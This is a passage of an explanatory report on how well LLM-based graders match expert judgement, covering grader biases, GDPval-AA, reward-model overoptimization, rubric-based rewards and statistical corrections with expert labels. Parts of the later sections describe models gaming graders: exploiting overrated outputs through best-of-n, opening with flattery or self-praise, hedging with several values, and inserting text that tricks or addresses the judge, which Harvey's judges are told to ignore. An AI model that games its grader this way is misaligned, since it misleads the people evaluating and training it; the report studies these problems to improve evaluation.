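Medical criteria leave more room for judgement. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a grader on 1,296 criteria for one model's answers about real laboratory reports. The grader's macro F1 was 0.930 against the majority verdict of three physicians. Zhao and colleagues also compared each physician with the other two, using a fourth to decide when those two disagreed, and the physicians averaged 0.904. The comparison is reasonably fair because each reference verdict is in effect the majority of three physicians, not counting the rater being tested.

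| What the criterion is about | Grader | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating clinical values | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying clinical information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Detecting critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Finding the relevant evidence | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Recommending what to do | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |

The grader trails the physicians only on critical errors, which could harm a patient if missed. That difference could be due to chance, as the grader's figure has an uncertainty range of 0.825 to 0.970. Zhao and colleagues also warn against concluding that the grader is better than physicians at judging the use of evidence, since the physicians often disagreed with each other on that.

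Automatic graders seem to have a larger lead in *JHealthBench-L*, for which Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of HealthBench's conversations to the Japanese healthcare system. Nine grader set-ups, tested on 997 criteria, had F1 scores from 0.795 to 0.851, while two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

Those figures aren't comparable. Hisada and colleagues compared the graders with final verdicts, which were set after a group that included physicians settled the disagreements. They compared the physicians only with each other, before that review. The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both judged, and the reviewers had to side with one of them on the other 24.4%. If the reviewers kept the verdicts the physicians agreed on, each physician matched about 88% of the final verdicts on average (75.6% plus half of 24.4%). This estimate favors the physicians because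 their own votes shaped the final verdicts, but the formula used for GDPval gives a similar figure, 86%. The best grader was therefore probably about as good as one physician. The researchers also chose it as the best of nine graders using the same data, which tends to inflate its score slightly.

### Checkable facts and overall quality

Graders match experts most often when a criterion specifies what to look for, and least often when they have to weigh one quality against another. Comparing different studies can't prove this, because they used different models and measures. For example, GPT-6 Luna is newer than the GPT-5 model behind GDPval's grader. The medical results are better evidence, because one grader judged the same model's answers throughout. The grader's macro F1 fell from 0.968 on calculations to 0.848 on applying evidence to a patient. The physicians' scores fell in much the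 same way, so part of the difficulty lies in the questions.

Graders don't necessarily come closest to expert performance on factual questions, because experts make so few mistakes about stated facts that even a good grader looks worse beside them. On questions that divide physicians, a grader can do as well as an individual physician and still be wrong fairly often. A finding that a grader matches experts is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the experts agree with each other.

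A factual rubric also moves the need for expertise from the grader to the person who writes the criteria. The *MKA* grader didn't receive the task's drawings and other files, because the criteria already contained the answers.

### Can a grader take an expert's place?

Slonim and colleagues replaced each of the three experts in turn with the grader and recalculated alpha. It came to 0.59, 0.55 and 0.59, compared with 0.56 for the original panel. If the grader had been much worse than the experts, alpha should have dropped. But with 69 analyses, the original panel's alpha could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.67, so the check could miss a moderate difference.

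Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a formal version in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human raters and works like this:

1. Set one expert aside. On every item, count how many of the remaining experts agree with that expert and how many agree with the grader.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the grader. Items on which they are level count towards both.
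3. Test whether the grader's share is higher than the expert's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the fact that the grader is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for each expert. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose Lawyer 1 and a grader have judged the same 100 pairs of memos. The grader does at least as well as Lawyer 1 on 85 pairs, and Lawyer 1 does at least as well as the grader on 90, so the lawyer's advantage is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. The grader succeeds against Lawyer 1 if there is convincing evidence that the true advantage is smaller than ε.

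This is a better test than comparing two averages, because the expert and the grader face the same items and the same reference verdicts. The result depends heavily on the margin, however. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human raters are experts, whose time is expensive. With three experts, and under the same assumptions as in the GDPval calculation, the expert's advantage is

(p − g) × (2p − 1)

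For GDPval's grader, the disadvantage is 0.08 × 0.64, or about 0.05. With enough items, it would easily pass at a margin of 0.2, even though it misses the consensus nearly one and a half times as often as an expert. A coin flip would have a disadvantage of 0.32 × 0.64, or about 0.21, and would only just fail. When experts disagree as much as GDPval's do, a grader barely better than guessing would therefore pass at 0.2. An evaluator should then choose a much smaller margin before seeing the results. At 0.05, GDPval's grader would be on the borderline.

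Passing also doesn't show which mistakes the grader makes. A grader could pass by being very good at checking calculations and still miss critical errors more often than a physician would. If critical errors are rare, missing them hardly affects the overall result. The evaluator needs a separate test on critical errors, with enough examples to detect a difference between the grader and physicians.

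### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

A grader may be too inaccurate to decide whether a single memo is fit to send but still accurate enough to compare two AI systems. Slonim and colleagues' grader missed the experts' average score for an analysis by a mean of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. But its scores were too high about as often as too low, and the errors nearly cancelled out, with a mean difference of 0.01. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the typical error in a system's average score over the 76 test questions is about 0.03.

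Random mistakes make good and bad systems look more alike. Suppose the consensus prefers one model's work to the human's in 60% of comparisons and another model's in 40%. A grader that is right 74% of the time would report about 55% and 45%, which keeps the models in the correct order but makes the gap between them about half as large. An evaluator therefore shouldn't compare a win rate from an automatic grader directly with one from human experts.

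The grader in *MKA* is also more reliable for total scores than for details. Its total scores for deliverables correlated with the experts' scores at 0.966, partly because wrong passes and wrong fails offset each other. But a task has 71 criteria on average, and if the grader's 3.8% error rate applied independently to each, it would get every verdict right on only about 6% of deliverables. A developer can use the totals to track progress, but shouldn't use the grader to certify that a particular report has no faults.

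A mistake that affects every system equally doesn't change the ranking. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with two versions of their rubrics, one machine-translated and one that physicians had adapted to Japan. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.817. But on identical answers, the verdict changed 17.7% of the time when the criterion had been reworded, compared with 7.3% when it hadn't.

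In one case, a user described chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 advised calling 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted one. None of the 54 answers from the 18 models met the translated criterion about emergency calls, while 48 met the adapted one. The error came from the rubric, but a grader that always misjudged the same point would also give nearly every patient-facing answer the wrong mark, and the ranking would still look fine.

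Grading errors that favour one model don't cancel out, and they matter most when models' scores are close. On the harder criteria in *MKA*, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 56.6% and 54.3%. If two models each failed 45% of such criteria, and the grader wrongly passed 7% of one model's failures and 12% of the other's, the second model would come out about 2 points ahead, roughly the gap between the two leaders. An evaluator who wants to rank close competitors therefore has to check the grader against experts separately for each model.

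## Where do automatic graders go wrong, and what happens when models are trained on their scores?

An automatic grader can agree with experts on 93% of deliverables and still put the worse of two AI systems first. Suppose lawyers would accept 600 of 1,000 memos by one invented model, Heron, and 550 of 1,000 by another, Plover. The grader is too harsh on Heron's terse style and too easily pleased by Plover's fluent one:

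| | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|
| Memos that lawyers would accept | 600 | 550 |
| Good memos that the grader fails | 60 | 10 |
| Bad memos that the grader passes | 20 | 50 |
| Memos that the grader passes | 560 | 590 |
| Agreement with the lawyers | 92% | 94% |

The agreement rate counts both kinds of mistake together. A model's score depends on the difference between them:

reported pass rate − true pass rate = wrong passes − wrong fails

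That is −4 percentage points for Heron and +4 for Plover, which turns Heron's five-point lead into a three-point deficit.

### Random and systematic error

*Random error* has less effect on a model's pass rate as the number of deliverables grows. If the grader misjudged 7% of memos at random, equally often in each direction, its mistakes would typically change the pass rate by about 0.8 points over 1,000 memos and 0.08 points over 100,000. *Systematic error* recurs whenever a deliverable has a certain feature, such as a terse style, so grading more deliverables doesn't reduce its effect. Heron would still lose four points over 100,000 memos.

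An agreement rate only limits how large the distortion can be. The grader could reverse the order of two models if the true gap between them were smaller than the sum of its error rates on each, which is 14 points here. The grader in *MKA* errs on 3.8% of criteria, so the limit is 7.6 points if that rate holds for every model. The four models' overall scores lie within 4 points of one another. The agreement rate alone can't rule out the worst case, but it is very unlikely, since every mistake would have to wrongly pass one model or wrongly fail the other.

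### Self-preference

Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader agreed less with experts when grading responses from capable OpenAI models. They link this to a finding by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) that language models often favour their own responses.

The grader's agreement with the experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another on models from other developers. This makes it more likely that the grader scores models from its own family differently. Good deliverables are also harder to tell apart from human work, which should lower agreement for any capable model, but that would lower the experts' agreement with one another too. Lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader scores models from its own family too high or too low. To find out, an evaluator has to subtract the experts' win rate from the grader's for each model separately.

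*MKA* used a grader from OpenAI to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. It also found no sign that the grader favoured OpenAI, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models. This is weak evidence, because Astra was 2.8 points behind the next model on the harder criteria and could have received a two-point bonus and still come last.

### Order and length

Many graders change their verdict when the same two outputs appear in the opposite order. A newsletter by Doroshenko lists results from testing 27 models for this. The most consistent, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro, reversed its choice 19.8% of the time. The rate surely depends on how close the outputs are in quality.

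Suppose two models are equally good, and a grader picks whichever output comes first in 20% of pairs and splits the other 80% evenly between the models. The model listed first then wins 60% of comparisons (20% + 40%), so an evaluator who always lists the new model first will wrongly report that it is better.

Length can sway both lawyers and automatic graders. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language model graders responded to an answer's wordiness and position.

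Some evaluators correct scores for length. Artificial Analysis, for example, reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). But a blunt length penalty could discourage a model from including something the client needs, such as the notice deadline.

### Rejecting good answers and deducting too much

The *MKA* grader wrongly failed 1.4% of all criteria in its comparison with experts. Some of these errors occurred because the grader required particular wording or structure where the experts accepted an equivalent.

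Such errors can also make a test's criteria seem harder than they are. *MKA* classes a criterion as hard unless four older models regularly pass it, and the same grader decides whether they pass. If the grader always rejects a correct answer because of its format, the criterion is classed as hard and no model can earn the credit. The researchers acknowledge that this affects a small fraction of the hard criteria.

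Evaluators sometimes choose strict matching on purpose. In Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis treats a file with a slightly wrong name as missing. Harvey's own version is less strict. A law firm might care about the filename if its software depends on it, but the rule doesn't measure the quality of the memo.

Numerical answers allow a better remedy for over-strict grading. In its test of data analysis, Artificial Analysis runs a program that accepts any answer equal to the reference value in the same unit and at the required precision. The program can overturn a language model's rejection but can't fail an answer itself, so it can only make grading less strict. It would have accepted "96.12" in place of a longer reference number if the question had asked for two decimal places, but it can't check whether two indemnity clauses mean the same thing.

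Deductions can cancel the credit for good work, as happened when GPT-5.4 graded legal memos. An excellent memo might earn 18 points and lose 6, while an intermediate one earns 15 and loses 3, leaving both with 12. The rubrics alone can't explain this, since the lawyers' own deductions hardly affected how the memos ranked.

One way to restrain a fault-finding grader is to have a second grader review its objections. In Harvey LAB-AA, one model lists statements that the source documents contradict or don't support. A second model checks each objection against the same documents and can dismiss it. If a serious objection survives, the deliverable scores zero. But the check deliberately excludes citations to case law and statutes, so a memo that cites an invented court case could pass.

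### Files that a grader can't open, play or run

Automatic grading excludes 12 public GDPval tasks. These are only 5% of the public set, but three of them are for software developers, an occupation with five public tasks. That leaves at most two tasks to grade automatically, so an automatic score for that occupation covers very little of its work.

Automatic graders can also have trouble with tasks that aren't excluded. GDPval's grader has limited ability to transcribe speech and handles other sounds poorly, which matters when it grades a film editor's work. The *MKA* grader failed some interactive pages because it read their code without running it. Eight of that test's 200 tasks ask for such a page.

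Graders can also miss how a file looks. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them, among other checks. Serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate with human graders rose by 5 points. But *MKA* found that Gemini 4 Carbon's score on GDPval barely changed when it couldn't view images (88.1% with the tool, 88.2% without), and concludes that GDPval's tasks mostly don't require vision. The score may also have stayed the same because the work was graded against GDPval's rubrics, which may give appearance less weight than experts do in a comparison. The two results come from very different models, so they can't settle which explanation is right.

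### What the usual remedies can do

*Swapping the order* of the memos is the cheapest remedy for a grader that favours one position. An evaluator can randomise the order, which adds no cost and stops any model from benefiting on average. Alternatively, the grader can judge each pair in both orders. This doubles the cost but shows which verdicts change with the order, and the evaluator can count those as ties. Neither method helps if the grader prefers the longer memo in both positions.

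Hiding who produced the work removes any effect of a famous name. But a grader may still respond to a familiar style, and the phrasing of a deliverable can reveal its origin, as happened in GDPval's human grading.

*Panels of models from different developers* reduce self-preference but don't eliminate it. Suppose each of three graders adds nine points to the win rate of its own developer's models. If each grader decides a third of the comparisons, the bonus falls to three points. The bonuses cancel when models from two of those developers are compared, but a model from a fourth developer gets no bonus, so its win rate against either of them is three points lower than it would be with unbiased graders.

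A panel can also improve individual verdicts if all its members vote. If three graders are each right 74% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83% of the time. But if all three overrate the same polished but careless memo, the majority verdict is no better than a single grader's. Adding a model from a fourth developer wouldn't help if it had the same bias.

### GDPval-AA: AI models judging AI models

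GDPval-AA uses all three remedies. Artificial Analysis has AI models do GDPval's 220 public tasks, and other AI models compare the deliverables two at a time. Each model's Elo rating is based on these comparisons. In this rating system, which comes from chess, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

The first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *Artificial Analysis*, a set of notes on a podcast interview with the company's George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, describes the judge as extensively tested and free of self-preference. In April 2026, Wharton School professor Ethan Mollick argued that having Gemini judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing", according to gentic.news' *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (2026).

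In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the single judge with a panel. It also set human performance at 1000 points and gave the test a 20% weight in its overall ranking of AI models, the largest of any component. Mollick objected again. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) lists the main complaints as AI judges, public questions and an unclear human baseline.

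The complaint about the baseline looks justified when one converts the ratings into win rates. Claude Fable 5 had 1818 points at launch. A lead of 818 points implies that it would beat the human professional's deliverable in

1 / (1 + 10^(−818/400)) ≈ 99% of comparisons

At 1531 points, GPT-5.5 would win about 95% of comparisons with human work. In OpenAI's original study, human experts judged that the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. Models improved a great deal between the two tests, and a chess-style rating formula can exaggerate large gaps. But automatic graders that simply preferred AI writing to human writing would also produce a win rate this high. Only experts comparing the same deliverables could show how much of the lead is real.

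The current panel is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of them, chosen at random, judges each comparison. The two deliverables appear in random order, without the names of the models that made them. Gemini always judges tasks with audio or video, so for those tasks the panel is again a single judge.

Artificial Analysis also allows for unreliable judges when it calculates the ratings. In the standard form of the model it uses, called Crowd-BT,

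P(judge prefers i to j) = η × p + (1 − η) × (1 − p)

where p is the Bradley–Terry probability that i is better and η is the judge's quality. If p is 80% and η is 0.9, the judge prefers i 74% of the time. But the company estimates η from past GDPval-AA judgements, which AI models made. A judge therefore earns a high η by fitting the pattern of the panel's verdicts. If one judge sided with human professionals against the other two, the method would mark it down.

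Grader bias matters most near the top of the rankings, where differences are tiny. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The three-point bonus in the earlier example would be worth about 21 Elo points between evenly matched models, enough to determine that order. There is no evidence that the panel's bias is that large, and the leaders' margins of error overlap. Artificial Analysis found little self-preference in its legal test, but that test used a different panel.

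The company's later changes answer part of the criticism. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave more weight in its overall ranking to tests with private tasks, to prevent gaming. It has since removed GDPval-AA from that ranking, although it still publishes the results. The judges are still three AI models, with no human experts, so the results show which deliverables those models prefer. Developers can use them to choose which models to try, but they don't prove that a model outperforms professionals.

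### When the grader's score becomes the target

A rare mistake hardly affects a measurement. Suppose one memo in 1,000 is useless but contains a sentence that tricks the grader into giving it full marks. In a check on 1,000 memos, this lowers agreement with experts by about 0.1 percentage points, which nobody is likely to notice.

Now suppose a developer generates several memos for each request and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-n*. With n memos, the chance of keeping a useless one is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 0.4% for four memos, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. The grader's error rate is the same in each case, but choosing the highest score favours memos it has overrated. Training on the scores strengthens this effect, because the model then produces more of whatever scored well in the previous round.

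Graders already need protection against attempts to sway their verdicts. The Harvey LAB-AA judges have instructions to ignore any text in a deliverable that addresses them or asks for a different verdict.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the first systematic measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against each of these, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

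The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the grader's mistakes take over. The peak is at d = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

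| Outputs to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, followed a similar curve, but with a logarithmic term. Larger reward models and more training data allowed more optimisation before quality fell. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping training early, and didn't produce better results at the same distance from that point.

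The reward models in the experiment learned little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and Yang and colleagues collected only 1,530 from lawyers. That threshold probably doesn't apply to today's models, since Buckley and colleagues improved a medical grader with only 93 scored answers. But even a grader that agrees with experts may quickly become unreliable when a model is trained on its scores.

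The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is not a person, but an earlier OpenAI study, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), found the same pattern with human raters. People liked the summaries more after moderate optimisation against the reward model, then less as optimisation continued, even though the reward model predicted further improvement.

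Using an automatic grader to choose among a few outputs seems fairly safe. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four versions of a deliverable and a GPT-5 judge pick one. They report this selection together with the new prompt that raised the win rate with human graders by 5 points, so it's unclear whether the selection helped. Choosing among four versions is also far too little optimisation to show what months of training on a grader's scores would do.

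### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can try to reduce such mistakes by rewarding a model for meeting specific criteria instead of for one overall impression. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) gave each training question its own rubric. A language model judged the answers against the criteria, and the resulting score became the reward. Yang and colleagues, who review this work, report that the trained models did better in medicine and science than models trained on a judge's overall rating, whether or not the judge had a reference answer. They also cite a study by Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to follow instructions better from rubrics than from a reward model trained on preferences.

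A rubric makes the target clearer, but a model can still exploit it. The short rubric for the contract memo gives points for the right answer, the notice deadline and a recommendation. It doesn't reward a model for putting the answer first. A model trained on it may also learn to list every deadline in the contract, since the rubric rewards mentioning the right one and doesn't penalise the others.

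A model can exploit a lenient grader even if the rubric is good. The *MKA* grader sometimes gave credit for a correct value that the deliverable mentioned but didn't settle on, so a model trained against it could raise its score by mentioning several values. The grader could then give wrong passes more often than it did in the comparison with experts.

Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a cruder version of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. Their models learned to open with flattery or to praise their own answers. The researchers added a rubric to catch this behaviour, but that approach only works for tricks somebody has noticed.

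The evidence that rubric training produces work professionals prefer is weaker than the evidence that it raises scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* measured its medical results on HealthBench, where a language model applies criteria that physicians wrote in advance, so no physician has to read the trained model's answers. A higher score could mean that the answers are medically better or just that they fit rubrics better.

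Yang and colleagues point out that much of this research assumes a rubric derived from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. That finding comes from fields with unusually clean reference answers, and they consider it an open question whether it holds for work such as legal drafting, where experts dispute the reference answers. Researchers could train one reward model on the lawyers' comparisons and another on their rubric scores, then compare the two on held-out tasks, but Yang and colleagues haven't done this.

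A convincing test would also need lawyers to compare memos from before and after training, on new tasks and without knowing which memo is which. They would need to repeat this at several points during training, because a single check could miss the peak in quality. With 400 comparisons at each point, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. If the trained model beats the original in 75% of comparisons scored by the grader but only 55% of those judged by lawyers, most of the apparent gain comes from features that raise only the grader's scores.

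### Keeping a grader up to date

Expert labels cover only the kind of work that models were producing at the time. In Singh and colleagues' study, automatic graders trained on older models' answers did worse on answers from newer models. This problem appears sooner when a model is trained on the grader's scores, because that model changes every day.

Christiano and colleagues saw this in their 2017 experiments with computer games. When they collected all the human judgements at the start, one agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up endless rallies. They got better results when they collected new judgements as the agent's play changed. For contract memos, lawyers would periodically judge a sample of the latest memos, and the developer would retrain the grader on the old and new verdicts together. Rubrics can also change during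 training, as in work by Rezaei and colleagues (2025), described by Yang and colleagues, that derives new criteria from comparisons of the model's outputs.

New expert evidence may also show that a test has been measuring the wrong thing. Harvey found that when two legal deliverables were both comprehensive, unsupported statements were a main factor in experts' choice between them. Artificial Analysis then added a check for such statements to its version of the test, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

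Changing the grader can shift scores even if the models stay the same. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of about 1890 on the test's original scale and 1638 on the June scale. The reference point has since changed again, from human performance to a DeepSeek model at 1600. A reader who compares ratings from different versions could mistake a change of scale for a change in ability.

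Freezing the grader keeps scores comparable but also preserves its mistakes as the models it grades change. An evaluator can instead update the grader and, before switching, run the old and new versions on a fixed set of deliverables that experts have judged, to see what changed in the grader. To learn whether the grader still works on new models, the evaluator needs experts to judge those models' output.

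Those checks can be fairly small if the bias is large. In the invented example, the grader favours Plover over Heron by eight points in total. If lawyers judged 200 memos from each model and the evaluator compared their verdicts with the grader's on the same memos, the estimate of that bias would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is precise enough to reveal it. Detecting a bias of two points would take many more memos, and the leading models' scores are often that close.

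## How much expert time can an automatic grader save?

Suppose an automatic grader passes 71% of 10,000 contract memos written by one AI system. The standard error is about half a percentage point, but if the grader's pass rate is five points too high, lawyers would accept 66% of the memos. Grading more memos can't remove a systematic error like this.

Comparisons between systems also become less reliable. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) ranked ten leading models on a multiple-choice test, using Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key. Llama's answers were 79% correct, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order.

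Even when an automatic grader agrees closely with people, relying on its scores can lead a study to report a difference between systems that doesn't exist. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated studies that used uncorrected grader scores to compare equally good systems. A sound test would report a difference in only 5% of such studies. In one simulation, about 37% reported one, although the grader's kappa against human raters was 0.81.

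### Correcting the grader with a few expert verdicts

Instead of replacing the experts, an evaluator can have them judge a small sample and use their verdicts to correct the grader's average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its name. It works as follows:

1. Run the grader on many deliverables and average its scores.
2. Draw a random sample of other deliverables, and have both an expert and the grader judge each one.
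3. Subtract the grader's score from the expert's for each deliverable in the sample, and average the differences.
4. Add this average difference to the grader's average from step 1.

If G is the grader's score, E the expert's score, N the number of deliverables that only the grader judges and n the number that both judge, then

estimate = average of G over the N + average of (E − G) over the n

variance = Var(G)/N + Var(E − G)/n

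The estimate is right on average no matter how biased the grader is, because any bias that raises the first term lowers the second by the same amount. Extra grader scores shrink only the first part of the variance. For pass/fail verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that Var(E − G) is the share of cases where the expert and the grader disagree, minus the square of the difference between their pass rates.

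Suppose lawyers judge 400 further memos:

| | Lawyer accepts | Lawyer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 240 | 40 |
| Grader fails | 20 | 100 |

The lawyers accept 65% of these memos and the grader passes 70%, so the average difference is −5 points. The corrected estimate for the AI system is 71% minus 5 points, or 66%. The lawyers and the grader disagree on 15% of the memos, so Var(E − G) is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.0 points. It would be 2.4 points using the lawyers' 400 verdicts alone.

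If the grader is weak, this plain version can be less precise than expert labels alone. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) shows that this happens when Var(G) is more than twice the covariance of E and G. The GDPval grader built by Patwardhan and colleagues, which agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, probably meets that condition. If there are no ties and each side wins half the comparisons, Var(E − G) is 0.343 and Var(E) is 0.25, so an evaluator using the plain correction would need 37% more expert verdicts than one without a grader for the same precision.

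*PPI++* (2023) solves this by adding a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the grader:

estimate = average of E over the n + λ × (average of G over the N − average of G over the n)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. The best value is Cov(E, G)/Var(G) × N/(N + n), which gives

variance = Var(E)/n × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between expert and grader on single deliverables. For the memos, λ and ρ both happen to be about 0.66. The estimate is 65.7% with a standard error of 1.8 points. Lawyers working without a grader would have to judge about 690 memos to be as precise.

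The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same small sample, so the method is unreliable with very few labels. Arawjo's software gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system being compared.

Correcting an automatic grader's scores with human scores can also reverse a conclusion. In a simulated example by Arawjo, new style rules improved AI-written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the grader gave longer feedback higher scores. The uncorrected scores put the new version 0.08 points behind the old one. The evaluator could correct this without knowing that length was the problem. With 15 human scores per version, the corrected estimate put the new version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

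### How many labels the correction saves

When grader scores are plentiful, N/(N + n) is close to 1, and the number of expert labels needed falls by a factor of 1 − ρ². For a study that would need 400 labels without a grader:

| Correlation ρ | Labels needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 364 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 300 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 204 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 76 | 81% |

A mediocre grader therefore saves very little expert time. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a ρ of about 0.63) and not using a grader whose ρ² is below 0.2.

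*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many grader scores are needed to reduce the number of expert ratings. Suppose a clinical study needs the precision of 200 expert ratings and ρ² is 0.7. Then 100 expert ratings are enough if the grader scores 400 items in total, and 65 are enough if it scores 2,000. The study still needs at least 60 expert ratings, however many items the grader scores.

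Real graders vary widely on this measure. With balanced results and no ties, an agreement rate of *a* corresponds to a correlation of 2*a* − 1. The GDPval grader's correlation is then about 0.31, which reduces the number of labels needed from 400 to 361. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers 68.3% of the time, which would reduce the number to about 346. The grader in Google DeepMind's *MKA* had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.91 with experts on single criteria. If ρ is about the same, the number falls to roughly 70, though most of those criteria stated the right answer.

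### Why disagreement among experts limits the saving

The correlation ρ compares the grader with single expert verdicts, which are noisy. If r is the correlation between two experts and c is the grader's correlation with the consensus judgement, and their errors are independent, then

ρ = c × √r

GDPval's experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, so r is about 0.42 on the same assumptions. A perfect grader has a c of 1, so its ρ² would equal r. Even with that grader, a study that would otherwise need 400 labels would still need about 234.

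Averaging several experts' verdicts on each deliverable raises ρ but doesn't save expert time. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, cites human ratings of creativity with a reliability of 0.39 for one rater and 0.84 for the average of eight. To match the precision of 400 single ratings, an evaluator with a perfect grader would need about 244 ratings, whether they covered 244 drawings once each or about 31 drawings eight times each. With an imperfect grader, it is better to rate more drawings once each.

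The correction also makes the result match what experts would say, including any mistakes they share. If lawyers overrate long memos, the corrected estimate will be too high for those memos. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) warns that expert labels can be unreliable, although its own tests treated them as the truth. On four collections of short texts, it found that two correction methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, came closer on average to a reference result than a small number of expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better on average, but prediction-powered inference was more consistent.

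### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved that a grader can at most halve the number of expert labels when it is no better at its job than the AI system it grades. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- Experts and the grader both give yes/no verdicts, such as pass or fail.
- The evaluator picks the deliverables for expert review at random and wants an unbiased estimate.
- The grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the AI system succeeds.

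Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and no unbiased method of combining the two kinds of verdict can do better than the tuned correction.

Suppose lawyers would accept 900 of 1,000 memos, and the grader gives the wrong verdict on 100. At best, it fails all 100 bad memos and 100 good ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the lawyers' (ρ²) is then 0.44, and each expert label gives as much information as 1.8 labels would without the grader. At worst, it passes every memo and saves no expert labels, even though it still agrees with the lawyers 90% of the time.

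A more accurate grader can save more expert time. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the AI system, where ε is at most 1, each expert label can be worth up to 2/ε labels used without the grader. For a grader that misjudges 50 of the 1,000 memos, ε is 0.5, so the limit is four.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real data. When GPT-4 was the automatic grader for comparisons of chatbot answers, each expert label was worth less than two expert labels used without a grader. This held for every model tested. It also held on a multiple-choice test, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased the savings, but each expert label was still worth less than two for the strongest models.

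The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the work, for example when a rubric states the notice deadline and the grader only has to look for it. It also doesn't apply when developers have enough data to train a specialised grader that outperforms the system, or when the system is a cheap, weak model. Developers may also be able to exceed the limit by choosing deliverables for expert review with a better method than random selection.

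The theorem's limit did not apply to the original GDPval study either, because the best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, well below the grader's 65.7% agreement with experts. Even so, the grader would have saved only about a tenth of the labels, because both its verdicts and the experts' were noisy. As AI systems improve, their success rates may exceed the grader's agreement rate, and the limit would then apply.

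An evaluator can also lose labels by choosing the wrong correction. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, studied a method that uses expert labels only to measure the grader's error rates:

true pass rate = (grader's pass rate − f) / (s − f)

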